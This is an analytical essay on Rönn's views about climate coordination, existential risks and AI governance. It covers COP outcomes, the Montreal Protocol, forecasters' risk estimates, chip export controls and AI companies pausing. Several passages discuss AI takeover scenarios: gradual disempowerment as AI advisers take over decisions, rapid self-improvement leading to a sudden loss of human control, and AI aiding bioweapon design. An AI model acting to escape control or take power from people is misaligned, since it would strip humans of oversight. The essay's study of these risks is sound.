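Rönn told Greenberg that all countries had agreed to phase out fossil fuels at COP28, the 2023 UN climate conference in the United Arab Emirates. More than a hundred countries wanted a phase-out, but the agreed text instead calls on countries to contribute to "transitioning away from fossil fuels in energy systems", each in its own way. The only thing it proposes to phase out is inefficient fossil fuel subsidies. Rönn also described 2050, 2060 and 2070 as countries' dates for ending fossil fuel use. These are mostly target dates for net-zero emissions, which a country can reach while still burning fossil fuels if it removes as much carbon dioxide as it emits.

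Even the weaker wording has been hard to repeat. COP31, held in Antalya in November 2026, ended without an overall agreement. The EU, the UK and several climate-vulnerable countries rejected a text that lacked clear references to curbing fossil fuels, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026). European Parliament Research's *COP31 climate change conference* (2026) attributes the failure to a small group that blocked such language. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, blame the EU for insisting on it when many developing countries would have accepted the text without it. Decisions at these talks need consensus, so a few countries can block the rest. Outside the negotiations, about 80 countries signed up to a goal of meeting 35% of final energy use with electricity by 2035.

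UNEP now projects 2.8°C of warming by 2100 under current policies and 2.6°C if countries keep their pledges, according to Deccan Chronicle's *UN Warns World on Track for 2.6°C Warming Despite Climate Pledges* (2026). In its *Emissions Gap Report 2025, Key Messages* (2025), UNEP projected the same warming under current policies but 2.3–2.5°C with pledges. It also warned that American withdrawal from the Paris Agreement would cancel about 0.1°C of the progress.

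Countries choose their own targets under that agreement, which dates from 2015, and face no penalty for missing them. Rönn still thinks it has steered investment towards clean technology and that the world would be even further behind without it. UNEP also says it played a key role in lowering the projections, according to Balkan Green Energy News' *By the end of the century, the planet will be 2.8°C warmer* (2025). Rönn's view of the agreement is in tension with his low opinion of bans without enforcement. An unenforced promise to cut emissions may work better than an unenforced ban on weapons, because a country that keeps its promise while others cheat loses some money but does not become vulnerable to attack.

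### The ozone treaty and cheap solar power

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is a challenge for any theory that competition leads to environmental ruin. Every country in the UN has joined it, and they have phased out about 99% of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. Scientists expect the layer to recover over most of the world by about 2040.

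The treaty made staying out costly by restricting members' trade in the chemicals with non-members, and richer members paid poorer ones to switch to substitutes. In the invented fishing example, a fleet always gains 1 by breaking the quota, so a trade penalty worth more than 1 would make complying the better choice. The threat works only if enough countries have joined, so the treaty took effect only after countries responsible for two thirds of consumption had ratified it. The treaty also had a way to detect cheating. In 2018, scientists measuring the air found that emissions of one banned chemical were rising again. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

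This supports Rönn's call for enforcement, but the largest players were not really in a trap. The economist Scott Barrett has pointed to American government estimates that the United States would have gained far more than it spent even if it had acted alone, mainly by preventing skin cancers. A handful of companies made most of the chemicals, and the biggest, DuPont, could expect to sell the substitutes. Fossil fuels are much harder to replace because, as Rönn told Greenberg, they are entangled with the whole world economy.

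Solar power is a better test, since no treaty required anyone to make it cheap. Rönn credits decades of German research funding and subsidies, followed by similar support in China. American research and Japanese subsidies preceded the German boom, which followed a 2000 law guaranteeing solar producers high prices for 20 years. Each doubling of the total capacity ever installed has lowered panel prices by roughly 20%, so ten doublings lower them by about 89% (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11).

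German electricity customers paid much of the early cost, and panels became cheaper worldwide. If the trap were as strict as Rönn's theory suggests, no country would have done this. Chinese firms then undercut the German manufacturers and many of them went bankrupt, which fits the theory better. But the same competition made solar power even cheaper. Whether competition harms the environment depends on which technology gives the advantage, and governments can change which one does.

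Solar and wind power have grown faster than the most optimistic forecasts since 2015, according to the summary in Desdemona Despair, but emissions from burning coal, oil and gas still rose in 2025. New solar plants are now cheaper than new fossil fuel plants in most places, as Rönn says, excluding the cost of storing power for the night, but a coal plant that its owner has already paid for is harder to displace.

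### Pressure on suppliers

Rönn also expects incentives to spread through trade. He told Greenberg that on average 90% of a company's emissions come from its supply chain, so a European company that promises net zero has to press its suppliers, often in Asia, to cut their emissions. Those suppliers then press their own suppliers. Carbon accountants call such indirect emissions Scope 3, a category that also includes emissions from customers using a company's products.

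In the third part of his summary, Rönn offers his company Normative as an example. In late 2023, Normative launched a Carbon Network, through which clients encourage their suppliers to join its platform and manage their emissions. Clients have invited an average of 19 suppliers each, and Rönn writes that thousands are now working to reduce their emissions. He gives no figure for the carbon saved. As Normative's founder, he had a commercial interest in the idea, because every supplier that joined was a potential customer.

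Rönn told Rutt that companies can improve their sustainability ratings by writing policies, which is much cheaper than cutting emissions. A supplier could respond to pressure from clients in the same way. The pressure depends on banks, investors and governments continuing to care, and some have lost interest. The Net-Zero Banking Alliance, whose members had promised to align their lending with net zero, closed in October 2025 after many of the largest banks left.

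### Rönn's hopes for technology

When Greenberg asked whether humanity would avoid major climate disasters, Rönn said he was not particularly optimistic. Politicians think about the next election, while the worst effects of climate change are decades away, and many remedies cost too much for what they achieve. He expects most of the progress to come from technology, especially if people succeed in building AI that reliably does what they want. He suggested that AI could help develop fusion power, and that swarms of robots could plant trees in deserts to take carbon dioxide out of the air.

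UNEP's most ambitious remaining pathway back to 1.5°C requires removing about 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide this century, equal to eight years of current emissions. Robots would make planting trees cheaper, but deserts lack water, and dark trees absorb sunlight that pale sand would reflect. Shani Rohatyn and colleagues estimated in 2022 that this extra heat would cancel about two thirds of the benefit of planting forests in dry regions. Fusion would help more if it became cheap, because nobody would then have to choose between growth and restraint.

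### From environmental damage to human extinction

Rönn writes that the race for resources may lead to a new mass extinction. This would be a terrible loss, but humans could survive the extinction of many other species. He does not explain in his summary how environmental damage would kill everyone or permanently prevent a recovery.

Heat alone is unlikely to do it. Steven Sherwood and Matthew Huber calculated in 2010 that some regions would start to become too hot and humid for people to survive outdoors at about 7°C of warming, and that the places where most people now live would become so at 11–12°C. Both figures are far above UNEP's projections, though those are central estimates and the climate could be more sensitive than expected. Warming could also melt ice sheets or release carbon from frozen ground, and the damage to harvests could be severe.

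Rutt offered Easter Island as a warning because its people cut down their trees until they could no longer build boats. The forest did disappear, but evidence has weakened the claim that the population then collapsed. In 2024 Víctor Moreno-Mayar and colleagues studied the genomes of 15 past islanders and found signs of steady population growth until the 1860s, when slave raiders arrived from Peru.

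War is a more plausible route, and Rönn's theory suggests it, since he argues that competition for resources makes stronger weapons worth having. India and Pakistan, both nuclear-armed, depend on the same rivers. After a terrorist attack in Kashmir in April 2025, India suspended the treaty that divides the water, and Pakistan said it would treat any diversion as an act of war. Water shortages did not start that dispute, but they could make the next one more dangerous. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated that climate change and nuclear war each have about a one in a thousand chance of causing an existential catastrophe within a century, and he stressed how uncertain such figures are.

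## Why Rönn puts AI first, and what that means for priorities

Rönn said on The Jim Rutt Show that AI is probably the biggest risk people now face, and on Clearer Thinking that it is more pressing than climate change. He gives no probability for an AI catastrophe, and of these dangers, he discusses a figure only for nuclear war. His ranking therefore rests on arguments about what AI can do and how competitors will use it.

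### AI as a source of other dangers

Rönn's main argument is that intelligence produced every earlier technology. In his summary, he writes that human intelligence has so far limited how deadly weapons can be, and that AI could remove that limit. In terms of Bostrom's urn of possible inventions, AI would supply a whole new urn. AI could start many arms races at once, where physics led governments into only one, for the atomic bomb. His examples include engineered viruses, tiny robots that people might breathe in, and doomsday weapons that a country might build as the ultimate deterrent.

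Greenberg objected that electricity and the internet also made many other inventions possible. Rönn replied that those are tools for particular kinds of work, while greater intelligence helps with everything, including invention. But a weapon also has to be built, which can cost far more than designing it. Los Alamos, where scientists designed the atomic bomb, accounted for only about 4% of the Manhattan Project's spending. Most of the rest went on plants that made enriched uranium and plutonium.

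The same gap weakens an example Rönn gave Rutt, about a company whose AI found 40,000 new chemical weapons. Researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals reported in 2022 that in under six hours their software had proposed 40,000 molecules it rated as highly toxic. Some were already known nerve agents, and the researchers did not make or test any of the molecules. Poisons do not spread from person to person, so the study has little bearing on human extinction.

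Evidence about engineered diseases is more relevant but mixed. In a 2025 test of practical virology, expert virologists scored about 22% on questions in their own specialities, and OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44%. A month later, Anthropic added safeguards to a new model because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training make biological weapons. Laboratory work is harder to learn from a chatbot. The research group Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt tasks similar to those involved in producing a virus. About 5% of those using AI completed the core tasks, compared with 7% of those with only the internet, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the AI group used models from mid-2025, and current models are far more capable.

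In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked specialists how much AI would raise the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. Their median estimate was 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on the same test, which it had already done. These figures are judgements, and 100,000 deaths is far from extinction, but a fivefold increase is the kind of effect Rönn has in mind.

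### Losing influence slowly or suddenly

AI could also ruin humanity's prospects without any new weapon. Rönn told Clearer Thinking that he was worried about gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence as companies and states hand work and decisions to AI. A company might keep its human chief executive while AI advisers made the real decisions, and rivals would have to follow if those decisions were better. If rulers could turn money directly into computing power, they would no longer need workers and would have less reason to care about people. Rönn compares humans in such a society to rats in a city, which live off what trickles down to them and control nothing.

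Rönn does not think safer technology would be enough to prevent this. He cites a 2016 study in *Science* in which most people wanted driverless cars to protect everyone, even if that meant harming the passengers, but were much less willing to buy such a car. He expects executives and generals to similarly choose AI that serves their own aims. The car example also suggests a solution, since a government can require every manufacturer to follow the same rule. People will still have votes and own companies while AI takes over the work, so a lot depends on whether they use that power early enough.

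In September 2025 Rönn feared this slow process more than a sudden loss of control because he thought it more likely. Making models smarter seemed to require exponentially more computing power, which suggested that change would be gradual. He said that he might change his mind, and that a breakthrough could let an AI rapidly improve itself.

Newer data weaken his reason for expecting gradual change. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the evaluation organisation METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated that this logarithmic measure fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast, after February 2026.

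The jump could still be a one-off. The forum user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research and unused computing power all at once. If so, much of the jump came from extra computing power, as Rönn's view would predict, and progress should slow once OpenAI has caught up.

Another METR report is harder to reconcile with slow change. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR found Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's own contribution to the research probably explained most of the acceleration. The two scenarios Rönn compares are therefore connected. A company that gradually hands its research to AI to keep up with rivals may bring a sudden loss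 of control closer.

### Counting the same deaths twice

If terrorists used AI to design a virus that killed everyone, it wouldn't be obvious whether to count that under AI or under pandemics, and Rönn's ranking depends on the answer. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* uses the term "existential risk factor" for something that raises the total risk without necessarily destroying humanity itself, such as a war between great powers. AI is a risk factor when it helps someone make a virus, and a direct risk when it takes power from people.

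Some invented numbers show why this matters. Say the chance of an existential catastrophe this century is 4% from AI directly and 3% from engineered pandemics, and that the pandemic figure would be only 1% without AI. The total is 7%. Making AI completely safe would remove 6 percentage points, the 4 from AI directly and the 2 that AI adds to pandemic risk. Stopping all engineered pandemics would remove 3. Those reductions add up to 9, more than the total, because either policy would remove the 2 points that depend on both AI and an engineered pandemic.

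AI can therefore be the biggest risk in Rönn's sense even if better protection against disease is the cheapest way to save lives. AI can also reduce risks as well as multiply them. Rönn hopes it will find medicines and cheap clean energy, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that AI systems are among the best tools for defending against dangerous AI.

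### What forecasters have estimated

In 2020, Ord estimated that AI had a one in ten chance of causing an existential catastrophe within a century. He put the chance at one in thirty for engineered pandemics and one in a thousand each for nuclear war and climate change.

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, specialists in each danger and "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions made forecasts about events before 2100. A catastrophe was defined as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years. The table gives the median forecasts.

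| Cause | Catastrophe: superforecasters | Catastrophe: specialists | Extinction: superforecasters | Extinction: specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.1% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear war | 4% | 8% | 0.07% | 0.55% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 3% | 0.01% | 1% |

Both groups thought AI was the most likely of the three to cause extinction. But the superforecasters thought nuclear war was more likely than AI to kill a tenth of humanity, so someone who cares mainly about deaths in the next few decades could reasonably rank nuclear war first.

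These estimates are old, and the forecasters underestimated how fast AI would progress. The median superforecaster expected an AI to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median specialist expected it in 2030, but it happened in July 2025. This is a reason to trust their figures for AI less, though faster progress in mathematics does not by itself show how dangerous AI is.

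In a larger survey by AI Impacts in late 2023, the median AI researcher put the chance of AI causing human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, at 5%. The survey did not cover nuclear war or pandemics, so it gives no basis for ranking AI against them.

People who agree on the cause of these dangers can still rank them differently. The historian Michael Bess, in *Planet in Peril* (2022), also blames competition for the dangers of fossil fuels, nuclear weapons, synthetic biology and AI. But he thinks the damage from AI and synthetic biology would probably stop at human extinction, while nuclear war or severe climate change could make the planet uninhabitable for most life.

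### Coordination as the top cause

When choosing what to work on, Rönn ranks global coordination above AI. He told Greenberg it was the most important cause, because a country that refuses to cooperate can build dangerous AI whatever the others do. He saw climate change as a place to learn how to achieve coordination.

His career fits this account. He became interested in AI safety in 2008 but left the field after his time at Oxford because newspapers illustrated the subject with pictures of Terminators and hardly anyone took it seriously. He returned after ChatGPT was released, when he found people much easier to convince. He had expected AI to reach its 2025 capabilities only around 2035. Both when he left and when he returned, he considered where he could make progress as well as which danger was greatest.

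Lessons from climate policy may not apply to AI, though, because a country that holds back on a decisive military technology risks its security as well as money. On the other hand, far fewer organisations can build the most advanced AI than can burn coal.

World government would be the most direct way to coordinate, but Rönn fears it could become a permanent tyranny, especially if its only goal were to prevent catastrophes. He illustrates this with Bostrom's thought experiment of a state that makes everyone wear a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, so that officials can stop anyone who starts building something dangerous. Bostrom meant it to provoke debate about the trade-off between freedom and safety, not to propose such a state.

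Rönn would accept more central authority if it were democratic. He told Rutt that the European Union shows states can give up some sovereignty voluntarily when they get enough in return, in this case access to a large market. Bess hopes the United Nations will be strengthened gradually over the next century, which is much too slow if Rönn is right about AI.

### Controlling supplies

Rönn's alternative depends on trade. He uses the term "governance node" for a supplier, investor or other link in a supply chain whose refusal could stop a dangerous project. Keen On America compares the idea with efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. For each danger, Rönn suggests a supply to control, but some supplies are much easier to control than others.

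| Danger | Supply to control | What helps | What gets in the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Advanced chips | The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines | Smuggling, and China's efforts to make its own chips |
| Nuclear weapons | Uranium | Enrichment usually takes large plants that inspectors can monitor | States can build plants secretly or expel inspectors |
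| Engineered pandemics | Laboratory equipment | Suppliers can check customers and their orders | Thousands of ordinary laboratories need the same equipment |
| Climate change | Fossil fuels | Large shipments are easy to track | Many countries sell them and nearly everyone buys them |

Nuclear controls have the best record. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Alliances helped too, because countries under American protection had less need for their own bombs. Rutt warned Rönn not to rely too heavily on such controls, since the Manhattan Project succeeded without computers or modern machine tools.

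Fossil fuels are at the other extreme. When European countries stopped buying most Russian oil after the invasion of Ukraine, Russia sold more to India and China. Biology is in between. Companies that make DNA to order can screen for dangerous sequences, which is more precise than restricting general equipment. But a customer can look for a company that does not screen.

Chips look promising because few companies can make the best ones. Rönn slightly exaggerates when he says more or less two companies design them, since Google and Amazon also design their own. The United States has restricted sales to China since 2022, but the Center for a New American Security estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips there in 2024. Rönn acknowledges that the restrictions also give China a stronger reason to build an independent chip industry.

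Rönn's company, Lucid Computing, aims to verify where chips are located. Researchers have proposed doing this by measuring how long a chip takes to answer a message. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if a message reaches a chip and back within 10 milliseconds, the chip cannot be more than 1,000 kilometres away. This could expose a smuggled chip, but it would not show how the chip is being used, and a customer abroad can rent a chip without moving it.

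Rönn would eventually like chips to block the training of any AI whose makers can't prove it safe. He admitted to Greenberg that this is unrealistic for now, partly because nobody can predict exactly what a large neural network will do. He thinks governments may accept such controls only after coming close to a major catastrophe. Relying on a near miss is uncomfortable, because he also argues that humanity must avoid every existential catastrophe.

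### Betting on reputations

Suppliers would also need to know whom to refuse. Rönn proposes "reputational markets", in which people bet on how much good or harm a company will do. Participants say what they value, such as health or a stable climate, and bet on measurable outcomes. A formula then turns the resulting forecasts into a score for the company. Doing business with a low-scoring company would lower a supplier's own score, so a chipmaker would have a reason to drop a reckless AI company.

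Somebody in the chain has to care about the scores. Rönn suggests pension funds, which manage $51 trillion in the richer countries of the OECD and should want the world to last until their members retire.

Rutt doubted that people could agree on the formula. In Rönn's example, bettors expect an oil company to emit 0.3 million tonnes of carbon dioxide and cost people 1,053 years of healthy life. With a weight of 0.05 for each million tonnes and 0.1 for each thousand years, its harm is

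0.3 × 0.05 + 1.053 × 0.1 ≈ 0.12

Suppose a second company emits 3 million tonnes but causes the loss of only 200 years of healthy life. Its harm is 0.17, so it looks worse than the first. If people care more about health and raise its weight to 0.5, the harm becomes 0.54 for the first company and 0.25 for the second, so the first looks worse.

Rönn answered that participants could rank outcomes, as people do in surveys for health economists, and that several markets could compete. He would see it as a good sign if the markets' scores converged, as bookmakers' odds do. Rutt pointed out that bookmakers' odds converge because anyone can profit from a gap between them, which isn't possible with two sets of values. Rönn accepted this, and his own figures support Rutt's point. Agencies' ratings of companies' social and environmental conduct have an average correlation of only 54%, compared with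 94–96% for credit ratings, which concern the much narrower question of whether a borrower will repay.

Rutt also worried about how to settle the bets, since it may be impossible to prove that a particular company's AI enabled a terrorist attack, and a company may hide the evidence. Rönn suggested that police could find chat records on an attacker's computer, and that a company's score should fall for as long as it withholds information.

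Another problem with bets on extinction is that nobody could collect the winnings. A market could still forecast smaller disasters that might give warning of larger ones, but its forecasts would be least reliable for the outcomes Rönn cares about most.

### Defences against particular dangers

Rönn does not expect reputational markets to be enough, so he also wants heavy investment in defensive technologies, including ultraviolet lamps that kill airborne germs, wastewater testing for new diseases, and locks in chips that prevent people from training large uncertified models. He co-wrote a report projecting a $270 billion market for technology that makes AI safer, and he now runs a company in that market.

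These defences may greatly reduce the risk without a world government. The specialists who thought AI could raise the yearly risk of a major epidemic to 1.5% expected most of that increase to disappear, leaving a risk of about 0.4%, if AI companies guarded their models and governments required DNA suppliers to screen orders and customers.

Better ventilation protects a building whatever other countries do, but some defences still need coordination. DNA screening, for example, can fail if a single supplier ignores it. Gradual disempowerment is a stronger case for Rönn's priority, because a company whose competitors are handing their decisions to AI has no comparable way to protect itself alone. A donor could therefore fund disease protection directly and put the money for coordination mainly into AI.

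### Whether anyone can pause alone

Rönn told Clearer Thinking that AI companies would not pause, even though their leaders had compared the danger to nuclear war, because a company that paused would lose investors and staff to its rivals. In November 2026, Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, though no incident had forced it to. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that the company wanted better security and better alignment (how reliably the model does what people intend).

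This counts against the strictest version of Rönn's claim, but six weeks is a short delay. Amodei writes that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so the delay uses up a noticeable part of a typical lead without necessarily erasing it.

Amodei agrees with Rönn about longer pauses. In the same essay he calls stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. But he thinks competition can also reward caution. He asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. In Rönn's terms this would be a Darwinian angel, though Amodei has an interest in believing that his company improves its rivals.

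AI companies have shown small signs of cooperation. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki published OpenAI's loss record, even though it would help competitors see where the company stood. He hoped that companies could use such figures to agree on shared safety measures. Less than two weeks later, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, released his company's record in return. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan warned that loss does not reflect the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve problems and write code. A company could therefore stay within a limit on loss and still make its models much more capable.

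Governments have done less. In September 2026 six American AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump also rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, 2026, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*), although the two countries have set up a hotline for reporting incidents.

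How much this matters depends on how long it takes to make AI safe. Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China. He wants the United States to pause as soon as possible, to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate a joint slowdown. If the talks failed, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without letting China win.
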